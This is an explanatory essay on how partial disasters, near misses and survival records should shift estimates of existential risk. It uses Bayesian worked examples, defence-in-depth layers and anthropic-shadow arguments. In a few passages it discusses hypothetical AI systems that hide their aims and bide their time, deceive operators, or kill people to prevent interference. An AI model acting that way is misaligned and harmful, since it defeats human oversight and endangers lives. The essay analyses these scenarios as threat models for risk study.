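# How People Read Partial Technological Disasters as Evidence About Existential Risk

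## Partial disasters and the forecasts they are compared with

Some researchers forecast that a technology such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. None of these catastrophes has happened, and many of the forecasts concern events that may be decades away. Meanwhile, technologies fail on a smaller scale, as when a reactor core melts or a virus escapes from a laboratory. People cite these accidents both as evidence that the forecasts are right and as evidence that they are overblown. Whether either inference is justified is partly a question of probability, while psychology is needed to explain why people draw them so readily.

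In a hypothetical example of this pattern, a laboratory works on an influenza strain that its researchers have altered to spread more easily. A tube breaks in a centrifuge. The ventilated cabinet around it should catch the spray, but the fan has failed, and a technician whose mask fits badly breathes in the virus. The last safeguard is a quarantine rule for anyone who was in the room. The technician goes into isolation, falls ill there and dies. Nobody else catches the virus.

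A biologist who has warned for years that such research could start a pandemic humanity would not survive says the accident supports her warning, because the virus got past the cabinet and the mask and into a human body, and next time it may go further. The laboratory's director says it supports his own view, because laboratories have several safeguards in case one fails, and together these held. Both have their facts right, but the biologist is citing the failure and the director is citing its containment. Every partial disaster includes both facts, and much of the dispute that follows is about which matters more.

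The same split appears in real cases. On shuttle flights before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, rubber O-rings (seals in the booster rockets) burned partly through. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), some people could have taken the burns to mean that the shuttle was flying outside its safe conditions, but the prevailing reaction, which not everyone shared, was that the mission had been safe because the ring had not burned all the way through.

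### Telling the terms apart

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *existential risk* in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists three ways humanity could lose this potential without dying out: it might never reach technological maturity, might reach it in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, or might reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

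These outcomes differ from very large disasters because they are permanent. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was much greater, because only extinction would end all the history that might have followed. Taken literally, the permanence condition implies that a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered.

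A *partial disaster* is a harmful failure of a technology that stops far short of the existential catastrophe someone has predicted from that technology. A *near miss* is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not. A *false alarm* is a warning of a harm that would not have come even without precautions. A *warning shot* is a disaster or failure that makes people take a larger future danger more seriously. Several of these terms can apply to one event. The laboratory accident is a partial disaster because the technician died, and it is also a near miss because it could well have caused a pandemic.

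The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is hard to classify. A reactor partly melted down and released some radioactive gas and iodine. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that activists have used to argue for regulating a technology, rates the harm as too small to measure. Anyone who counts only deaths will hesitate to call the accident a disaster. It was a disaster for the plant's owners, who lost a reactor, and a near miss with respect to a large release of radiation. An event is a near miss only relative to some worse outcome, and people who argue about whether an accident "nearly" became a catastrophe often have different catastrophes in mind.

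The 1986 Chernobyl accident poses the opposite difficulty, because it was a major disaster but had no path to extinction. AI Impacts puts the toll at about 30 deaths within three months and cites a disputed World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 excess cancer deaths. A virus can pass from person to person until it has reached everybody, but a reactor fire does not spread to reactors in other countries. Chernobyl may still bear on existential forecasts indirectly, for instance by showing how badly an institution can follow its own safety rules. The invented laboratory accident, with its single death, would be stronger direct evidence about a pandemic that ends humanity.

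Some readers find this sorting offensive. *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the field, objects in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that Bostrom's scheme places genocide in a less serious category because it targets one people and leaves the rest of humanity alive. This objection has force against ranking harms by how much they matter, but much less against sorting events by what we can learn from them about extinction. That sorting depends only on whether the same process could have continued until everyone was dead.

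The hardest case to interpret is a harm that expensive precautions prevented. Suppose the laboratory replaces every fan and mask after the accident, and ten years pass without another infection. The biologist raised a false alarm only if there would have been no infections with the old equipment either, and nobody observed what would have happened with it. A newcomer looking at those ten years might still conclude that her alarm was false. The protection of the ozone layer is a similar case. Scientists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, would deplete the layer, measurements over Antarctica revealed the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. When a warning is followed by precautions and then by little harm, the record of harm alone can't show whether the warning was false or the precautions worked.

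### Two senses of "warning shot"

Writers on AI use "warning shot" more than any of the other terms, and they use it in two senses. In one sense, it means a type of event. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* (NickGabs, 2022) uses it for a situation in which AI visibly causes significant but not catastrophic damage. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum essay, similarly defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. An event can meet either definition regardless of what people later think of it.

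The other sense of "warning shot" is defined by an event's effect on opinion. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, counts as a warning shot any event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI. He then specified that "substantial" meant more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive must change their minds. One reply objected that with a bar this high, COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for existential risk from pandemics, and that there might never be another warning shot for any existential risk.

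EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, combines the two senses. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by raising concern. The entry uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including a persuasive book, and "fire alarm" for a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, but notes that people use all three terms as synonyms. Three Mile Island does not meet the entry's definition of a warning shot because it was not a global catastrophe, although NickGabs treats it as the model of a warning shot.

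The distinction matters because a common argument treats one sense as if it implied the other. The argument is that AI will cause smaller disasters before a large one, so there will be warning shots (the event), so people will recognize the danger in time (the effect). The last step needs its own argument. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, disputes it in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025). She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on some other explanation or lost interest, so the event has happened without the effect.

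The essayist Gwern goes further in a comment quoted under Elmore's essay, saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." He thinks that people who promise to take a risk seriously once they see a warning shot have promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. This objection is fair if "warning shot" means an event that changes minds, but not if it means a type of accident, which one can describe beforehand without mentioning anyone's reaction. It is therefore sensible to use "partial disaster" and "near miss" for the events and to keep "warning shot" for those that did change minds. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 forum post, draws much the same distinction by asking separately whether a warning shot will occur and whether it will succeed. Judging whether such events do change policy requires historical evidence.

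### Four claims inside one forecast

The statement "This technology could destroy humanity" contains at least four claims, and an accident can support one while counting against another.

One claim is that a *mechanism* exists, for example that the altered virus can infect people through the air, or that an AI system can come to act against its makers' intentions. A single accident can settle this claim. If the director doubted beforehand that the strain could infect humans, one sick technician would end that doubt. But the accident has to involve the mechanism in the forecast, not just another mechanism of the same technology. According to an answer to Kokotajlo, people might cite even a self-driving car crash as evidence about AI risk. If the car crashed because it failed to detect a lorry, that is very weak evidence about machines that pursue their own goals.

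A forecast also implies something about *frequency*, that is, how often the mechanism gets started, and about *reach*, how far it runs once it has. Occurrence bears on frequency and containment on reach, and the two can pull in opposite directions. Suppose experts expect 20 escapes of the virus in a century and think that one escape in 2,000 would end in extinction. The risk over the century is then about 20 × 1/2,000, or 1 per cent. After the accident, inspectors find that escapes are twice as common as anyone had thought, and also that quarantine works twice as well. The new figure is 40 × 1/4,000, which is again 1 per cent. The biologist and the director have each learned something true that favours their side, and the forecast has not moved. (The numbers are invented, and real accidents seldom offset each other so neatly.)

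The remaining claim is about *timing*. A forecast may name a date, or it may tie the catastrophe to a stage of development that the technology has not yet reached. Small accidents before that stage need not count against the forecast, unless it implied that there would be none. Some forecasts about AI implied nearly that. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that there is only a very narrow range between systems too stupid to do frightening damage and systems too smart to fail if they tried to take over, and that a system within that range would probably bide its time. One critic replied that there would be plenty of visible failures well before then, with AI systems embezzling funds and threatening their users. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early arguments about AI safety often assumed that no meaningful public failure would precede the catastrophic one, an assumption that now looks weaker.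 An accident in which an AI system deceives its operators and gets caught would support the claim about mechanism but count against the version of the forecast in which everything seems fine until it is too late. Supporters who cite such an accident as evidence for the mechanism should also acknowledge that it weakens this claim about timing.

### Why nobody can score the forecast as a whole

Bostrom reported in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the matter, and that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. Most forecasts can be checked against outcomes. A weather forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, and over many days a scoring rule compares those probabilities with what happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives a common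 rule, the Brier score, as 2 × (1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster assigned to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2.

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives, the pessimist scores 0.02 and the sceptic 0.000002, so the sceptic wins because lower scores are better. If humanity dies out, the pessimist would score 1.62 and the sceptic about 2.00, so the pessimist would win, but no one would be alive to calculate the scores. The sceptic therefore wins whenever someone can score the forecasts, even if the pessimist judged the danger better.

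Existential catastrophes that leave survivors avoid this problem, but the survivors may be unable to tell whether one has happened. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a worldwide totalitarian takeover, assisted by AI, that seems highly likely to last forever. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, people living shortly after the takeover could not be certain that one had happened, because the dictatorship might still fall.

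The long wait before forecasts can be checked is also a problem. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* put the chance that the forecasting site Metaculus will still exist in 2100 at 6 per cent, that a given user will be alive at 1 per cent, and that such a user would still care at 15 per cent. Together these make a chance of about one in 10,000, which gives users little incentive to be accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found signs that the lack of feedback affects people's forecasts. They had specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on short-range questions, argue for four months, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. The researchers think this fits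 people who look for confirmation of their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback falls. It also fits people who sincerely believe that the danger comes late, and the pattern alone can't show which explanation is right.

A forecaster with no score to point to has to persuade people by other means. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such numbers, and they count only three ways to support them: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective estimates. Induction works fairly well for asteroids and volcanic eruptions because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom points out that we have no such track record with the new technological risks, and there are no past extinctions to count either.

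Partial disasters are the closest thing to past cases in the dispute over existential risk. They happen on known dates, investigators can establish how far they went, and people on both sides survive to argue about them. But they are an awkward sample, because the events that would be most informative about a coming catastrophe are mostly very improbable, while likelier events are much less informative, as Karger and colleagues (2022) note. In their example, a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would dramatically raise the probability of nuclear extinction, but they put the chance of such an attack, for illustration, below 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far likelier and would barely change the probability of extinction. Most of the accidents people argue over are more like the skirmishes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence,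 can be used to work out how far any one of them should change a belief.

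## What a partial disaster can show about a larger one

How far an accident should change anyone's mind depends on how probable it was under each of the views in dispute. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and an event E, the odds form of Bayes' rule is:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Here P(H₁ | E) is the probability of H₁ given that E has happened. The fraction on the right is the *prior odds*, or how much more likely someone thought H₁ was than H₂ before the event. The middle fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the event if H₁ is true divided by its probability if H₂ is true. Multiplying the two gives the odds that person should hold after the event. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An accident that was quite probable under one hypothesis can still lower the odds of that hypothesis relative to another, if the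 accident was more probable under the other.

### One accident under three hypotheses

Suppose people disagree about a technology, and there are three possibilities. If the technology is Dangerous, an accident happens in half of all years, and 20 per cent of accidents run on to catastrophe. If it is Resilient, accidents are just as common but only 1 per cent of them run on. If it is Safe, accidents happen in only one year in 20, and again 1 per cent run on. To keep the sums simple, no year has more than one accident. (All these numbers are invented.)

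| Hypothesis | Year without an accident | Stopped accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Resilient | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Safe | 0.95 | 0.0495 | 0.0005 |

This year an accident happens and the operators stop it. A stopped accident is about eight times as probable if the technology is Dangerous as if it is Safe (0.40 against 0.0495), so it is strong evidence for Dangerous over Safe. But it is slightly less probable if the technology is Dangerous than if it is Resilient (0.40 against 0.495), so it is also weak evidence for Resilient over Dangerous.

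A supporter of the technology initially gives Dangerous a probability of 0.05, Resilient 0.25 and Safe 0.70. An opponent gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. After a stopped accident, each person multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by the probability of such an accident under that hypothesis. The supporter's products are 0.020, 0.124 and 0.035, which add up to about 0.178. He divides each product by that total to get his new probabilities. His estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe is then the average of the three hypotheses' risks, weighted by those probabilities.

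| | Dangerous | Resilient | Safe | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter, before | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Supporter, after | 11.2% | 69.4% | 19.4% | 1.5% |
| Opponent, before | 60% | 35% | 5% | 6.2% |
| Opponent, after | 57.7% | 41.7% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The supporter's and opponent's estimates should move closer together, though by very different amounts. The supporter's estimate more than doubles because he had thought accidents were rare. The opponent already expected accidents, so she learns little from this one, and she becomes slightly less worried because it was contained.

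Her estimate falls so little because containment is weak evidence here. Even a Dangerous technology has four in five of its accidents stopped, so the containment of one accident favours Resilient over Dangerous by only about 1.24 to 1, whereas its occurrence favours Dangerous over Safe by 10 to 1. It would take 11 stopped accidents in a row for containment to count as heavily against Dangerous as the occurrence of one accident counts for it. After ten consecutive years with one stopped accident each, the opponent's estimate would fall to about 2.1 per cent. The supporter's would rise to about 1.6 per cent after the second year and then fall to about 0.7 per cent, almost where it began, although by then he would no longer believe that accidents are rare.

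Existential forecasts usually involve much smaller shares than 20 per cent. Suppose one side thinks that one accident in 2,000 would lead to extinction and the other thinks one in 20,000. Both sides expect nearly every accident to stop short, so it would take about 5,100 consecutive accidents that stopped short to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1. We can't use the single success that the laboratory's director cites to tell a remote danger from one ten times as remote.

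### Years without an accident

If a stopped accident raises someone's estimate of the danger, a year without one must lower it. This follows from a rule known as *conservation of expected evidence*. For any hypothesis H and any event E that either happens or does not:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The probability someone assigns today must equal the average of the probabilities they might assign tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way must therefore balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. The supporter's figures fit this pattern. He gives a stopped accident a probability of about 18 per cent, and it would raise his estimate from 0.66 to 1.48 per cent. He gives a year without any accident a probability of about 82 per cent, and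 it would lower his estimate only to 0.42 per cent. The remaining 0.7 per cent is the chance of a catastrophe. If he treats every quiet year as uninformative, he cannot consistently treat an accident as evidence of greater risk.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on probability, uses a historical example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes of someone violating the rule in its title. In February 1942, the Californian politician Earl Warren testified about the supposed danger of sabotage by Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been none, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because it convinced him that the saboteurs were waiting for their moment. He would surely also have counted it as evidence of saboteurs if sabotage had occurred. Organized saboteurs might wait, but an absence of sabotage is still more probable if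 there are no saboteurs, so it should have made Warren less worried.

A reader commenting on the essay partly defended Warren. If there could be no saboteurs, disorganized saboteurs or a disciplined secret organization, then the absence of sabotage favours the organization over the disorganized saboteurs. This is correct and compatible with the essay's point, since the absence of sabotage favours "no saboteurs" over both. Kokotajlo's argument that a dangerous AI system would probably bide its time has the same structure. A system that is hiding its aims may be almost as likely to behave well as a system with nothing to hide. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety, but it would be evidence of danger only if the hiding system were *more* likely to behave well.

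With more than two outcomes, the rule allows an estimate to fall after several of them, as long as it would rise enough after another. The opponent's estimate falls from 6.18 to 5.98 per cent after a stopped accident, and to 5.91 per cent after a year with no accident. But she also expects a catastrophe with a probability of about 6 per cent, and a catastrophe would raise her estimate to 9.7 per cent. Weighted by probability, that rise exactly balances the two falls. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise the estimate upward, which is a problem of selection effects.

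### When two people may reasonably move apart

Supporters and opponents of nuclear power who read the same account of a contained breakdown have ended up disagreeing more than before. This is an example of *belief polarization*, in which two people with opposing views each grow more confident after seeing the same evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this response can be rational, although many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational.

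A simple illustration is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is better. Both reason correctly, but they start from different assumptions about how the evidence bears on who is the better player.

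Alice and Bob disagree about a fact that connects the board to the players. Jern and colleagues also prove a less obvious result about people who agree on every such connection and differ only in their priors. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, two such people must share a likelihood ratio, so their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions when another factor, about which they have different priors, also affects how probable the evidence is.

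The accident example contains such a factor. The question is whether the technology is Dangerous, but one that is not might be either Resilient, with frequent accidents, or Safe, with few. After a stopped accident, both people would have to become more worried if everyone agreed that the only alternative to Dangerous was Safe, and less worried if everyone agreed that it was Resilient. They converge because the supporter's main alternative is Safe and the opponent's is Resilient.

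Changing only how the supporter and the opponent spread belief over the alternatives can make them diverge, even if the table of probabilities for each kind of year stays the same. Suppose the supporter now thinks the technology is almost certainly Resilient (0.05 for Dangerous, 0.90 for Resilient, 0.05 for Safe). The opponent's figures are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, so she thinks a technology that wasn't Dangerous would hardly ever have accidents. After one stopped accident, his estimate of the yearly risk falls from 0.95 to 0.90 per cent and hers rises from 6.0 to 8.6 per cent, though neither has made a mistake. With the table's probabilities, a stopped accident should make someone more confident that the technology is Dangerous unless they think that, if it is not Dangerous, it is at least 79 per cent likely to be Resilient.

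Jern and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the nuclear experiment. Supporters may have had a "fault-tolerant" worldview, in which breakdowns are inevitable but a good plant contains them, while opponents had a "fault-free" one, in which a safe plant does not break down. They claim only that the experiment can't rule out this reasoning, not that the participants used it. The explanation also doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. When they simulated pairs of people using randomly drawn probabilities, in three kinds of situation where opposite movement is possible, the pairs diverged in between 5 and 12 per cent of trials.

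They also tested whether people's reasoning responds to prior beliefs as the theory requires. They showed 417 people recruited online a chart of how common four invented diseases were, two in each of two classes, and asked which class a patient's disease belonged to. The participants then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test named a common disease and the other a rare one, so a good reasoner would suspect that the test naming the rare disease was wrong and become more certain. When participants were also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent became more certain, against 22 per cent in a control condition where the tests named only the class. Without that question, the most common response in the same condition was to become *less* certain (40 per cent), though more people still became more certain than in the control condition. This is fair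 evidence that some people correctly use their background beliefs when evidence conflicts. It is weaker evidence about people who have argued over reactors for years, because the diseases were imaginary and no one had a stake in them.

There is also a limit to what differing priors can justify. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out that the standard Bayesian assumptions require a person's present opinion to match their estimate of their own future rational opinion. This rules out *predictable* polarization, whatever background beliefs the two sides hold. So an opponent who knows she will be more worried next year, whether or not there is an accident, should be more worried now. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions because he thinks predictable polarization can be rational. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether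 the next spin comes up red, black or green, which no set of priors could make reasonable.

It is therefore hard to tell from a single change of opinion whether someone is reasoning well. It would help more to know how many accidents they had expected from a technology that was not dangerous. *Rational Irrationality (2016)*, on polarization over climate change, makes some progress on this by fitting networks of beliefs to experimental data.

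### Which layer of defence an accident tests

The three hypotheses treat everything between an accident and a catastrophe as a single step, with a single probability of 20 or 1 per cent. An inquiry after a real accident can usually learn more than that, because it can find out which safeguards failed and which held. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction between three layers of defence. *Prevention* makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts at all. *Response* makes it less likely that a catastrophe grows into a global one. *Resilience* makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, for instance because some people live in isolated places or have years of stored food. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then

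p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience as well.

In the laboratory accident, prevention (the cabinet and the mask) failed and response (the quarantine rule) held. (One sick technician is far less than Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mean by a catastrophe, and they grant that the boundaries between layers aren't sharp.) So the biologist has evidence that c is higher than people thought, and the director has evidence that g is low. Neither has learned anything about e, because the technician's death in quarantine doesn't show whether an escaped virus could reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples.

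Uncertainty about e, which the accident does not reduce, can matter more than everything the accident revealed. Suppose c is 0.2, g is 0.1 and e is 0.01, which makes p one in 5,000. If the inquiry doubles c, p doubles to one in 2,500. But if e could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, p could be anywhere from one in 500,000 to one in 500 before the accident, and from one in 250,000 to one in 250 after it. The estimate has doubled but is still uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Two people who disagree about extinction because they disagree about e can accept the same findings about the laboratory and still disagree as much as before.

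How much an accident can show about our ability to respond to a larger disaster depends on how the harm grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a risk *cascading* if it grows through many moderate steps, like an epidemic. A *leverage* risk grows enormously in one or a few steps, as when a false alarm leads a government to launch its nuclear weapons. A *large* risk, such as an asteroid strike, is already global when the damage begins. A small outbreak is an early stage of the same process as a pandemic, so stopping it tests our response to one. A false alarm that an officer recognizes in time tests only our ability to prevent nuclear war, since no missiles are launched and there is no damage to limit. Their example of an AI risk is a system that rapidly improves itself and kills people to keep them from interfering. They count this as a leverage risk if a single improvement in an algorithm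 sets it off, but allow that it might cascade rapidly instead. If it cascaded, small failures of AI systems would tell us more about our ability to respond.

Failure rates estimated from separate accidents can be multiplied together only if the failures are independent. If the cabinet, the mask and the quarantine each fail one time in ten, independently, the virus would get past all three once in a thousand times. But a laboratory that neglects the cabinet's fans may neglect its masks and its quarantine for the same reason, and then the chance that all three fail together could be close to one in ten. Evidence that one safeguard failed through neglect should therefore reduce confidence in the others, including those that held this time.

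A partial disaster can also change the risk it is evidence about. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, the usual precaution against such collisions. Someone who had studied the attack only as evidence of how dangerous airports are would have missed its most important effect. A disaster can also prompt changes that reduce the risk. If a laboratory replaces its fans after an accident, its past failures become a poor guide to its future ones.

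### Whether small accidents predict large ones

Tracing each layer is laborious, and safety managers have long hoped to learn about large accidents by counting small ones. The best-known attempt is by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded in 1931, from work with about 1,500 organizations, that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio holds, a factory with 600 harmless accidents should expect about two major injuries, and a manager who halves the harmless accidents should prevent one of them.

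The evidence for the ratio is poor. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports Fred Manuele's finding that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why. Heinrich's original files no longer exist, so nobody can check his work. Course notes from the University of Alberta cite a 2010 critique by Anderson and Denkl, who object that the ratio is hard to replicate and that reducing common, harmless incidents will not necessarily reduce rare, serious ones.

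That last objection would hold even if Heinrich had counted perfectly. His triangle of 300, 29 and 1 shows how many accidents of each kind happened, not whether the small and large ones have the same causes. A chemical plant could halve its slips and cut fingers with better floors and gloves and be no less likely to explode. Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* describes a Campbell Institute white paper that revises the triangle on these grounds. According to the white paper, only some near misses have the precursors of a serious injury or death, and the rest could not have become one.

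The three hypotheses have the same problem in a simpler form. Dangerous and Resilient technologies both have accidents in half of all years, but the yearly risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent for Dangerous technologies and 0.5 per cent for Resilient ones. Someone could count accidents for a century, know their frequency very precisely, and still not know which risk they faced. To find out, they would have to look at what the accidents were and how close each came to catastrophe.

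The University of Alberta notes summarize Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which the failure of one component interacts with others and the disaster cascades. Perrow expects this in complex, tightly coupled systems, where parts that depend on each other have little slack between them. Each failure in such a system might look trivial alone, and the danger would lie in a combination nobody had yet seen. Critics ask why such accidents are not more common if they are inevitable, and note that the theory can't predict when or where one will happen. But if Perrow is right about a technology, a long list of trivial failures is weak evidence that it will never fail seriously.

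### Extrapolating from the size of past disasters

There is a more mathematical way to get from small disasters to large ones. One assumes that disasters become rarer with size according to a *power law*. In a power law, the rate of events that kill at least x people is proportional to x raised to the power −α, where the exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. If events with at least 10,000 deaths come once in ten years, the average wait for an event with at least x deaths is

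10 × (x / 10,000)^α years.

At an exponent of 1, an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, while at 0.5 it is only about three times as rare. The difference grows with the size of the gap. An event that killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive would be 800,000 times as deadly as one that killed 10,000. It would be 800,000 times as rare at an exponent of 1, but only about 900 times as rare at 0.5.

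| Exponent | Wait for 1 million deaths | Wait for 8 billion deaths | Chance of 8 billion deaths in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 years | about 8,900 years | about 1.1% |
| 0.75 | about 320 years | about 270,000 years | about 0.04% |
| 1 | 1,000 years | 8 million years | about 0.001% |

A person who takes extinction risk seriously could use the top row and a sceptic the bottom row, both starting from the same record of disasters. A century of such a record would contain only about ten events with at least 10,000 deaths. An exponent estimated from ten events has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about a third of its value. If the best estimate were 0.75, then exponents of 0.5 and 1 would each be about one standard error away, and the data would fit both tolerably well. The waiting times for extinction that these two exponents imply differ by a factor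 of nearly 900.

More data would narrow the estimate of the exponent, but it would not show that the same exponent holds for events of every size. The largest events in the record might be a thousand times smaller than extinction, and the curve beyond them is an assumption. The curve could overestimate the risk if the process runs out of material, as a reactor fire does, or underestimate it if the process becomes harder to stop past a certain size, as an epidemic might when there are too many patients to quarantine. The record was also kept by survivors, which raises the problem of selection effects again.

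The power law is least believable for the largest catastrophes. At an exponent of 1, events that kill at least 99 per cent of humanity are only about 1 per cent more frequent than events that kill everyone. The formula therefore implies that a catastrophe deadly enough to kill 99 per cent of people would almost always kill the rest. In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, it sets e close to 1, which means that resilience would almost never save the remaining people, although they would probably be the hardest to reach. It also gives a positive probability to events with 20 billion deaths, which is more people than are alive. A forecaster can correct for this by separately estimating whether the last survivors would die, but the record of smaller disasters contains no cases on which to base that estimate.

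## Arguments that surviving, or a small failure, proves little

In the calculations with the invented technology, the opponent was less worried after ten contained accidents, because a dangerous technology would probably have caused a catastrophe by then. Two arguments challenge this use of survival as evidence. One is that people who look back will always find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was, because otherwise nobody would be left to look back. The other is that a machine capable of killing everyone would not fail on a small scale first, so the accidents people see come from weaker machines and have little bearing on it. Both arguments can be used to dismiss the same record of survival, but their premises differ, so one could be right and the other wrong.

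### The anthropic shadow

An observation selection effect is a distortion of the evidence that arises because only survivors are there to observe it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give a simple model of one. Suppose a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption has a probability P of happening in some period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. The share of surviving histories that contain the catastrophe is then

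PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, the chance of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the chance that observers survive one (Q) is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 survive theirs. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50 per cent, or 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate such risks, more so when Q is lower. They call the histories that nobody could observe the anthropic shadow.

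Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival doesn't show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only live in places that have escaped destruction.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a critical forum essay, divides the argument into two steps. The first is that planets with surviving observers have had fewer catastrophes, on average, than the true rate would suggest. This is correct, as the 1,000 planets show. Critics reject the second step, which is that an estimate based on our own record will be too low because we live on such a planet.

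Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow argument leaves out part of the evidence. Suppose that Q is 0.1 and that survivors with a record of one eruption in 11 periods want to compare a high rate (P = 0.5) with a low one (P = 1/11, the frequency in their record).

- A planet with the high rate would survive all 11 periods only about once in 700 times, and a planet with the low rate about 39 per cent of the time. Survival therefore favours the low rate by about 280 to 1.
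- Among the planets that survive, 39 per cent of those with the high rate have exactly one eruption in their record, against 10 per cent of those with the low rate. The eruption therefore favours the high rate by about 4 to 1.

Together these favour the low rate by about 72 to 1. One head in 11 coin tosses would favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same amount, so the danger of extinction has made no difference. On Thomas's reading, Ćirković and colleagues account for the second effect but neglect the first, though he says he finds their exact position hard to decipher. Their factor of 5.5 is correct for working out how many eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know P, but survivors should not multiply the frequency they observe by it.

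An obvious objection is that a coin toss, unlike a volcanic eruption, can't kill the observer. Thomas responds by imagining Jill, a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes. She studies Earth's history and can clearly treat the survival of life there as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows as much about the eruptions as she does. He could not have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but Thomas argues that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

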